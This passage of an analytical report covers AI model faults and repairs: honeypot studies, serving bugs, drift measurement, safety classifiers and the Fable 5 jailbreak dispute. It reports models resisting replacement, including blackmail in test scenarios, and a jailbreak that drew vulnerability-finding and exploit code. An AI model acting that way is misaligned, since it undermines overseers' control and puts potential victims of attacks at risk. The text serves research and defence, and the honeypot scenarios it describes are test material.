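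The company has gone further for Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026 but kept open to all paying subscribers, and to developers on request, as Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains. It makes no such promise for other models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, praised the commitments as going beyond anything at other AI labs, but said much remained to be done to keep old models accessible. Storing a model's weights does not help users who miss it. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* also lists researchers losing access to models for comparative studies among the downsides of retirement.

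Anthropic also has a safety reason for handling retirement carefully. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being replaced, and it sometimes took harmful actions to prevent its replacement when the scenario left it no other option. Anthropic hopes that preserving models' weights and recording their preferences will make retirement less alarming to them. It has also tried to train models not to behave this way.

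### Whether a fault can be trained away

That attempt shows how training can remove the symptoms of a fault while leaving much of the fault in place. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used three sets of honeypots, which are test scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, in this case by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaging research, or framing somebody for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases on average.

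Kutasov and colleagues tried to correct this by training the model on similar scenarios. They used Claude to generate tens of thousands of them, then fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts, all of which showed the AI behaving well. The rate of misbehaviour fell only to 15%.

Kutasov and colleagues then improved the answers by adding instructions to Claude's system prompt while it wrote them, for instance to be open about uncertainty and to respect rules and human decisions. They removed these instructions before training, so Sonnet 4 was trained only on the resulting answers, which discussed the ethics of the situation more often. This worked much better. They also tried a quite different dataset, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice. The table shows the size of each dataset in tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes.

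| Training data | Tokens | Honeypot misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, good behaviour with ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude drafted each piece of advice, then rewrote it to fit Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without the rewriting, the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training.

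Training on 3 million tokens of advice and training on 85 million tokens of scenarios similar to the honeypots gave equally good results on the honeypots. In a separate automated audit for many kinds of misbehaviour, the advice data gave the best overall result of the datasets compared, while training on the honeypot-like scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour.

Anthropic saw something similar in a model it released, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Training on honeypot-like scenarios cut the model's blackmail rate almost to zero, but in situations far from that training it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the broader methods. A narrow repair like this can be worse than it looks, because the model now passes the test that exposed the fault even if it still misbehaves elsewhere, so the developer can no longer rely on that test.

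Kutasov and colleagues think the original fault came mainly from a gap in the safety training. Nearly all of that training was ordinary chats, so when the model had to act as an agent with tools, it fell back on patterns from its initial training, which included science fiction about dangerous AIs. In line with this, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in one set of scenarios when the AI had a name other than Claude. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not specifically about blackmail. Most of these experiments used Anthropic's small and medium-sized models. Kutasov and colleagues also warn that even a score of zero on the honeypots cannot rule out harmful behaviour in untested situations.

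Broader training data has not solved the problem for Anthropic. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour is now one of the interpretability team's priorities.

Other evidence is more encouraging, and some of it concerns sycophancy. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Yueh-Han, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents search for ways to train ten faults out of small open-weight models. For each fault, the agents tried to improve the model's scores on three to five benchmarks at once. They measured progress on each benchmark as (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline), the share of the gap between the original score and a perfect one that the training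 had closed. The agents maximised the geometric mean of these shares (the nth root of the product of n shares). A method that closed half the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero, so the agents could not succeed by improving the score on only one benchmark.

For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvements generally held up in open-ended audit conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. This fits the results from Anthropic's honeypots. More varied training has a better chance of changing the behaviour itself than training against one kind of test, which tends to fix only the results on that test.

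Even the successful repairs were partial, and they probably made the models worse at following instructions. In two runs on sycophancy, the agents closed only 23% and 29% of the gap. After repair, instruction-following scores fell for all ten faults, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Yueh-Han and colleagues checked for lost abilities, but with 200 test prompts they could reliably detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. Any single drop could therefore be chance, though a drop in all ten cases probably is not. The researchers also did not test whether the repairs would survive extensive further training on other tasks, which a model like GPT-4o would go through at its next update.

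For a fault like GPT-4o's, these results favour training on varied examples that include the reasons for a frank answer, and keeping at least one sycophancy test out of training. OpenAI's new launch tests can fill this role only if the company does not also tune its models to pass them. Thumbs-up ratings stopped being an independent check once OpenAI made them part of the reward.

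## Finding faults in a running service: Claude's quality regressions

In August and September 2025, Anthropic's Claude models gave some users worse answers for weeks because of bugs in the software that served the models. In NIST's terms, changes on the operational side of the service had damaged its functionality. OpenAI's trouble with GPT-4o, by contrast, came from deliberate updates to the weights.

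### Three bugs at once

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains what went wrong. The company runs Claude on three types of chip (Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs), and each needs its own optimised code. Anthropic wants users to get equally good answers from all three, so it has to check any change to the serving software on each one.

The earliest bug was a routing error. On 5 August the software began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had configured for a forthcoming million-token context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). On 29 August a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests among servers, sent many more short requests to those servers. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some people got one bad answer after another while others noticed nothing. About 30% of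 people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

On 25 August Anthropic misconfigured its TPU servers, which corrupted some of the output. An optimisation occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain a Thai word, or a piece of code might contain an obvious syntax error.

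The remaining bug affected how the software picks the next token. On TPUs, some steps of this calculation used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit, so they could give different results for which token was most probable, and the software sometimes dropped the best candidate. Anthropic had noticed the symptom in December 2024 and added a workaround. On 26 August 2025 it deployed what it thought was a proper fix and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a deeper bug. A fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and numbers of requests processed together. Switching on debugging tools could also change whether the bug appeared.

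| Bug | Models | Share of requests | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% from 5 August, 16% in the worst hour on 31 August | New routing rules from 4 September |
| Corrupted output | Opus 4 and 4.1 until 28 August, Sonnet 4 until 2 September | Not published | Rollback |
| Token selection | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Not published | Rollbacks from 4 September, then an exact method |

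Anthropic accepted that the exact method runs slightly less efficiently. It could not reproduce the token-selection bug on Sonnet 4, but rolled back the change there too as a precaution.

### Why the bugs took weeks to find

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first tell their reports apart from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but staff did not immediately connect the increase to that day's load-balancing change.

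Anthropic also explained the problems in stages. Willison (2025) quotes an early notice in which Anthropic said that Opus 4.1 had been worse for some requests over 56.5 hours, and that the company had rolled back the software responsible. According to the status page *Model output quality* (2025), by 9 September the company had found two bugs affecting other models and was still looking into complaints about Opus 4.1. Three days later it added Opus 3 to the list.

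Anthropic's checks included benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks by engineers and initial releases to a small group of users. The benchmarks missed the regressions partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. For example, a coding agent may write a syntax error, see the error message and fix it. It would still pass the test, but a user would have waited longer and paid for more tokens.

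Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis further. Anthropic restricts when engineers can read users' conversations, especially those that users have not reported, so engineers often couldn't examine the faulty answers they needed to reproduce a bug. Users have good reason to want these rules, and Anthropic promised tools for investigating feedback without weakening them. It also promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous evaluations on the systems that serve real users.

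Anthropic also admitted to relying too heavily on noisy evaluations. To see how noise can hide a fault, suppose one reaches 1% of requests and cuts their success rate from 80% to 40%. The average falls by 0.01 × 40 = 0.4 percentage points, to 79.6%. If an engineer tests n prompts before the fault and n after it, chance alone typically makes the two measured rates differ by about √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / n), the standard error. For the drop to equal two standard errors, n must be 4 × 0.32 / 0.004² = 80,000 prompts in each sample. Even then, the measured drop would exceed two standard errors only about half the time.

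If the same fault reached 16% of requests, as the routing error did at its worst, the average would drop by 6.4 points, and about 350 prompts per sample would be enough to detect it. Testing the faulty servers separately would take about ten. Anthropic's plan to test live systems could therefore help a great deal if it compares results for each server as well as the average.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

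In spring 2026 users complained again, mostly about Claude Code. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a widely shared analysis, apparently by Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD. The analysis found that between late February and early March, Claude had gone from reading several files before changing anything to editing almost at once, and was making more mistakes. Many people suspected Anthropic of deliberately weakening the model to save computing power, which the company denied. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that Laurenzo had probably misread some of the data, because Anthropic had hidden the model's full reasoning from users without reducing it.

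On 23 April, in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in its products:

- On 4 March it lowered Claude Code's default effort setting, which governs how long the model reasons, from high to medium. Long reasoning had made the program seem frozen. Anthropic's tests had shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits, but users preferred the better results, and it reversed the change on 7 April.
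- On 26 March it tried to make resuming old sessions cheaper by deleting Claude's earlier reasoning once, after an hour's inactivity. A bug deleted it again on every later turn, so Claude kept working while forgetting why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April it added strict word limits to the system prompt. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm, but a broader set of tests included one on which scores fell by 3%. Anthropic removed the limits on 20 April.

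Only the change to the effort setting was a deliberate trade of quality for speed. It cannot explain every complaint. Nolan quotes Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, who had set effort to the maximum and still found Claude sloppy and repetitive. The memory bug might explain his experience. But if the decline that Laurenzo measured began in late February, it started before any of the three changes.

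Much of this had also happened the previous year. The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic again struggled to distinguish complaints from normal variation, its evaluations did not at first reproduce the problems, and it found the causes with the help of detailed reports from users. This time, the company could immediately confirm that its programming interface and the software running the model were unaffected, but tests of those systems could not catch a fault in Claude Code, which runs on top of them.

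Staff also missed the memory bug because they were not always using the same product as customers. An internal experiment made the bug harder to reproduce, and a change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning suppressed it in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested public versions. Anthropic promised to have more employees use the exact public version, to test every system prompt change on each model, and to gradually release any change that might reduce quality. Rajesh Jethwa, chief technology officer of the consultancy Digiterre, told LeadDev that Anthropic's account was a constructive step but noted that it came about seven weeks after the first change.

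### Measuring drift

A developer can look for drift by comparing a model's current distribution of responses with a stored baseline. Garcia-Lorite and Merino build such a baseline in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) by running the same prompt many times under fixed settings, each time in a new session. They group answers that mean the same thing and record each group's share of the total.

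The distance between the two distributions, D(p_t, p_0), can take several forms. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares:

D(p_t, p_0) = ½ Σ |p_t(i) − p_0(i)|

The total variation distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. Suppose a model used to answer 90% of a set of prompts, refuse 5% and hedge on 5%, and now answers 80%, refuses 12% and hedges on 8%. The distance is half the sum of the differences, ½ × (0.10 + 0.07 + 0.03) = 0.10, which means that a net 10% of responses have moved to a different category.

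Garcia-Lorite and Merino point out that such a distance does not show whether a change is good or bad. More refusals are an improvement if the prompts ask for help with crimes, but a fault if they ask for recipes. The choice of categories also matters. Claude's corrupted output would not have shown up with these three, because an English answer with a Thai word in the middle would still be counted as an answer.

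Chance alone also produces some distance: two samples of 100 responses from an unchanged model with the 90/5/5 split would differ by about 0.04 on average. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) therefore first compares a model with itself to measure how much apparent drift is noise. He then fine-tunes copies on known proportions of harmful advice to find the smallest real change the method can detect. With a modest number of questions, the method reliably detected shifts of a few percentage points in two small open-weight models. Most of the noise came from the models' own variability, and less from the AI judge that scored them, so adding questions helped more than improving the judge.

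Kaplan also shows two ways to miss real drift. In a preliminary run covering seven kinds of behaviour, some individual scores changed but the overall score did not. In a model that reasons before it answers, reasoning hid the effects of the harmful training. When up to three-quarters of the training advice was harmful, the model's answers looked the same as those of a model trained only on correct advice, but with reasoning switched off, its behaviour got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. Companies often shorten reasoning to save time or money, so a developer needs a separate baseline for each reasoning setting it offers.

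### The 2023 dispute over ChatGPT

An early study of drift shows how easily people can misread a measured change. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two OpenAI models. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5 got much better at it. GPT-4 also became less willing to answer sensitive questions, and both models made more formatting mistakes in code.

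Many users took this as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, replied that the study showed changed behaviour, not lost ability. In the earlier version of the study that they criticised, all 500 test numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. When they tried 500 composite numbers, they found that the March GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite", without either really checking. The study had also marked code as a failure if it would not run exactly as returned, so the June version lost marks for adding helpful text around its code.

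The criticism of the all-prime test is convincing, but it does not fully settle whether the March version was better. The 84% and 51% come from a revised test that includes composite numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out composites with factors below 30 to prevent shortcuts, so the March version may have been better at recognising those easier composites. Zou, who co-wrote the study, told Scientific American that it was very difficult to say in general whether either model was improving or declining.

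The distinction between a change in behaviour and a loss of ability may matter less to users. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that either can break a product just as thoroughly, because developers build their prompts around how a model currently responds. The distinction matters more for repair, since a new prompt may get the model to use an ability it still has.

### What outsiders can measure

Anyone with access to a model's API can check cheaply whether the model has changed. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the single letter "x" every hour and request one token, along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. They compare the average values from one 24-hour window with those from the next. Over more than four months, they monitored 189 endpoints (each is one company's offering of one model) and found 37 suspected changes,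 34 of them in open-weight models. At GPT-4.1's prices, this costs about $0.14 a year per endpoint. However, only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return these probabilities.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, detect changes to a model using only the text of its replies. They set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, so that the model should always choose its most probable token. Then they look for prompts on which two tokens are almost tied, because even a tiny change to the model can break the tie. To find these prompts, they send many short ones three times each and keep those that produce different replies. They compared new replies with old ones using total variation distance and detected lasting changes in 8 of 53 endpoints over 23 days. One provider confirmed in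 its public changelog that it had replaced a Mistral model with a different one.

Neither method can show whether an update, a new chip or a bug caused a change, or whether the answers got worse. Both would also struggle to detect a fault like Claude's routing error in its first weeks. The second method sends 15 requests per check, so if 0.8% of requests are misrouted independently, a check has only an 11% chance of reaching a faulty server. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) similarly found that another test did no better than chance when a provider secretly used a substitute model for 20% of requests. That test could also raise false alarms when two companies ran the same model with different software.

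Measuring quality directly costs more. After Anthropic's 2025 postmortem, an independent group set up a tracker that runs Claude Code on a set of programming tasks every day (Feedbagel, *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*). In early 2026, the Hacker News user qwesr123 reported in *Claude Code daily benchmarks for degradation tracking* that the tracker showed a statistically significant drop of about 4% over a month. A tracker that runs 50 tasks a day can have a standard error of 7 points on a single day's score, so it needs weeks of results to detect a drop that small. Heavy users can also use their own session logs, as Laurenzo did to show how Claude's way of working had changed on real engineering tasks.

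## Filters around a released model: Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it worried that the model might help people do serious harm, such as planning a cyberattack or developing a biological weapon. Its main protection against this was a set of safety classifiers around the model. The company changed the classifiers twice over the next two months, in July to block more requests and in August to block fewer.

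### From written rules to a classifier

Anthropic builds these classifiers from a constitution, a list of plain-language rules about what to allow and what to block. The company also uses the word for its statement of how Claude should act. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives an example for chemical weapons, with rules that allow explanations of high-school chemistry and forbid help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. The allowed topics are essential because a classifier trained only on forbidden material would probably learn to flag chemistry in general.

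A language model with no training in refusing requests then writes questions on all the listed topics, with harmful and harmless answers. Software translates and paraphrases these examples, and rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The researchers add ordinary harmless requests and fine-tune a language model to tell harmful text from harmless. To cover a new danger, or to stop blocking something innocent, they edit the rules, generate new examples and train again.

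The 2025 system had two classifiers. One read the user's request before the model answered. The other read the answer as the model wrote it and, after each token, estimated p_t, the probability that the complete answer would turn out to be harmful. If p_t rose above a threshold, the software cut the answer off. Training minimised this loss:

L = λL_NTP + Σ L_BCE(y, p_t)

Here y is 1 for a harmful example and 0 for a harmless one. L_BCE is −log(p_t) for a harmful example and −log(1 − p_t) for a harmless one, so it is largest for confident mistakes. L_NTP is the usual penalty for predicting the next token badly. It has a weight of λ and discourages the classifier from fitting its examples too closely. As training went on, the highest estimate so far gradually replaced p_t in the sum, because in real use a single high estimate is enough to end an answer.

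Sharma and colleagues then tried many pairs of thresholds for the two classifiers. They kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks while holding false positives on harmless requests below fixed limits.

### What the first version stopped and what it cost

Anthropic tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets detailed answers to nearly all the dangerous questions in a field. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on ten forbidden questions. Nobody found a technique that got all ten answered in even half the detail an unprotected model would give. One apparent success came from a bug in the serving software that let some text through after the classifier flagged it. The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable as a product.

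A later version covered only chemical weapons and was far more practical. Anthropic's shorter account, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that it cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. It used 23.7% more compute and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 extra refusals, too few to rule out chance. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's wider rules, which also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the false-positive rate was about 1.74%. Broader rules flag more harmless requests, and Fable 5's rules would be much broader.

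Human attackers did better than the machine-generated attempts. In February 2025 Anthropic opened a public demo with eight forbidden questions, and 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours on it. No one got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did over the next two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. They had some advantages over a real attacker, since the demo graded their answers immediately and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week.

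### The 2026 successor

The 2025 classifiers judged requests and answers separately, but some answers look harmless unless they are read with the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads both together. This took 50% more compute because a larger model had to check every answer.

To save compute, a lighter check runs before the larger classifier. In the final version, this check is a probe, which adds almost no compute because it reuses activations that Claude computes anyway. If the probe's score is high enough, the exchange goes to the larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores, giving 55% of the weight to the probe's. The probe can raise many false alarms without annoying users, since an alarm only sends the exchange to the larger classifier.

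Cunningham and colleagues ran this system on a month of real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic as a shadow deployment, meaning it judged conversations but didn't act on its verdicts. The probe passed only about 5.5% of exchanges to the larger classifier. The table compares the versions. A bypass is high-risk if it got useful answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Compute (2025 design = 100) | High-risk bypasses per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
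|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 28 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is the clearest improvement. Anthropic estimates that the final system uses extra compute equal to about 1% of what it takes to run Claude Opus 4. The company also says the refusal rate is 87% lower than in 2025, down from 0.38% to 0.05%. But the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073% in Cunningham and colleagues' comparison, so most of that drop cannot come from the new architecture.

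The evidence that the final system is more secure is encouraging but limited. In about 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours, testers found one high-risk bypass. At the older design's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final system. Experts outside the bounty programme found some for the version with a small classifier in front, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

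### One model behind two sets of filters

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026 with classifiers that flagged requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competing one). Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, handled flagged requests instead, and the software notified the user. Early data showed this happening in fewer than 5% of sessions. Fable 5 also had hidden limits on AI development work.

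That is much higher than the 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5, although the first figure counts sessions and the second counts requests. If each session had 20 requests, all equally likely to trigger the filters and independent of one another, a 5% rate per session would mean about 0.26% of requests, still about five times the rate for Sonnet 4.5.

Fallback makes a false positive less annoying, because the user still gets an answer from a good model. It protects against misuse only if the fallback model lacks the dangerous ability, so the developer has to test for that ability again whenever it upgrades that model.

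Claude Mythos 5, released the same day, has the same weights as Fable 5 but no cybersecurity filters. Anthropic offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that defend important software. Anthropic also planned a trusted access programme for biology, to give selected researchers the model without the biology and chemistry filters but with the cybersecurity filters.

A filter that sees only text cannot make that distinction. A company's own security tester and a criminal may send exactly the same request to break into a server. Anthropic says that what separates the two cases is who is doing the work and under what authorisation. It sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories:

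| Category | Examples | How Fable 5's filters should treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better control who has access |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, installing patches | Allow |

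### The safety margin

The filters also block some requests that Anthropic believes are probably harmless, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic calls this zone the safety margin. It covers much of the low-risk category and some of the benign one.

A simple calculation shows why a developer might want this. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, H the cost of answering a harmful request and F the cost of diverting a harmless one. Diverting is the better choice when pH > (1 − p)F, or:

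p > F / (F + H)

If H is 1,000 times F, the filter should divert any request with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful, even though nearly all the people it diverts may be innocent. Fallback lowers F, which justifies a wider margin. A developer who thinks routine debugging carries little realistic risk of harm would set H much lower and consider the same margin far too wide.

The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. A technique that gets slightly past the filter may reach only requests inside the margin, which were probably harmless. Anthropic distinguishes these minor jailbreaks from narrow harmful ones, which unlock one dangerous behaviour, and universal ones, which unlock a whole class of them.

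Anthropic gave the filters on Fable 5 a much wider margin than those on any earlier model. At first it blocked almost all biology requests, because it thought the model could substantially help someone develop a weapon. In the month before launch, the company had doubled the number of people working on cybersecurity safeguards by moving staff from other teams, but building precise biology filters would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Broad filters let people use the model for everything else in the meantime.

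In tests before launch, an outside bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, and Fable 5 complied with none of one external partner's harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks. However, the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short initial test. Anthropic said it was probably impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak. It aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone used them widely, and required all traffic on these models to be stored for 30 days, partly for this purpose.

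### Three days on the market

On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, with concerns that people could jailbreak Fable and Mythos, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Amazon is one of Anthropic's partners and investors. Amazon researchers had found a way around one of Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities for them and written code showing how to exploit one.

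Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to a source at Anthropic, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without explaining the threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a formal order that barred all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

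The order imposed a licence requirement under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. In a letter to the Commerce Department, the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) said this appeared to be a significant new use of export controls. In practice, the government forced the developer to withdraw the model, the most drastic correction a developer can make, over a fault the developer considered minor.

The government had good reason to worry about the filters. Anthropic said that Mythos 5 was better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts, and only safeguards kept the public from using the same abilities through Fable 5. When a company that knew the product well reported a hole in those safeguards, the report deserved urgent attention. A US official also said the government had run its own tests, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived*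 (2026).

It is fairly clear that Anthropic declined to withdraw the model voluntarily, but the two sides disagree about whether it also refused to fix the flaw. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. An administration official said the company's unwillingness to address the concerns had damaged trust. But a source close to Anthropic said the company had received no details and had never refused to fix anything, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

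Anthropic mainly replied that the bypass had unlocked no special capabilities. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company argued that a narrow jailbreak should not be grounds for recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Every developer's safeguards have similar weaknesses, it said, so the same standard would stop nearly all new releases.

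Later tests supported this. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, including its small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could write code to exploit the one in question. If so, suspending Fable 5 did not keep that particular help from attackers. The tests do not show whether somebody could have developed the technique into something more dangerous, which officials may reasonably have feared in the first few days.

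Many security experts sided with Anthropic on the suspension. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter against it that nearly 150 security leaders signed. "They've set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research," Stamos told Axios (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). The letter made the same point about other models. Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that attackers probably already had frontier models or ones almost as powerful, and that policy restrains only defenders.

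This argument is strongest for the kind of work in Amazon's report, since finding a flaw is the first step in fixing it. It is weaker for abilities that only Mythos-class models have, because a failed filter could give attackers something new, while defenders can still get those abilities through trusted access.

### A tighter filter and the return

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the group comprised more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the suspension.

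Anthropic trained a new classifier on the behaviour in Amazon's report. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and the company says the information in the remaining cases is not detailed enough to help an attacker. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, the Center's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

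A 99% block rate would not be enough by itself to stop a persistent attacker. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. In practice the attempts would not be independent, and offline monitoring would easily notice somebody who set off the classifier 99 times, which helps a filter that has to decide in seconds.

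The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Security professionals had already complained that Fable 5 blocked much of their ordinary defensive work, and CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* expected the change to make this worse. Anthropic itself said the newly blocked behaviour was routine defensive work that gave attackers no special help. If that is right, the repair made the product more annoying for developers while adding very little security, and its main benefit was ending the suspension.

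Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research. Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under President George W. Bush, welcomed the end of the restrictions but said the episode showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking". Anthropic also wanted more predictable policy, and asked for laws that would apply equally to all frontier developers.

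### Scoring a bypass

Part of the trouble in June was that the two sides had no shared way to say how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since drafted a severity score with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It rates a cybersecurity jailbreak on four criteria:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools they already have, including weaker AI models.
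- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public one gets full marks, while one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted researcher has kept confidential, gets zero.

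The sum of the four scores determines a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can raise the level if it seems too low for the danger, for instance because nobody can fix the problem soon, but they cannot lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however easy or widely known it is.

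Under that rule, the same jailbreak can become less severe over time. Anthropic's example is a model that can find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could find the flaw in December 2021, so a jailbreak that unlocked this ability would have been severe then. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so the same jailbreak would score zero.

Measuring against existing tools is sensible because blocking one model achieves little if attackers can use another. But the score then depends heavily on which tools the reviewers choose for comparison and how well they test them. The method also suits Anthropic, which argued in its defence in June that other models could do the same. By Anthropic's account of Amazon's findings, the jailbreak added little or no capability and would have received a very low score. The government might accept the formula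 but dispute the inputs, so independent testers would need to be able to check them.

A common scale could still help by linking severity to an agreed response. For the worst jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to start deploying temporary protections as soon as it has confirmed the severity. It is also setting up a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. Under such a scale, a developer would normally fix a minor bypass while the model stayed online.

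### Loosening the biology filter

Biology users complained because Fable 5 sent most of their questions to a weaker model, including ordinary ones about symptoms or lab results. Anthropic acknowledged that this would frustrate people with legitimate questions, and on 7 August it announced a narrower filter.

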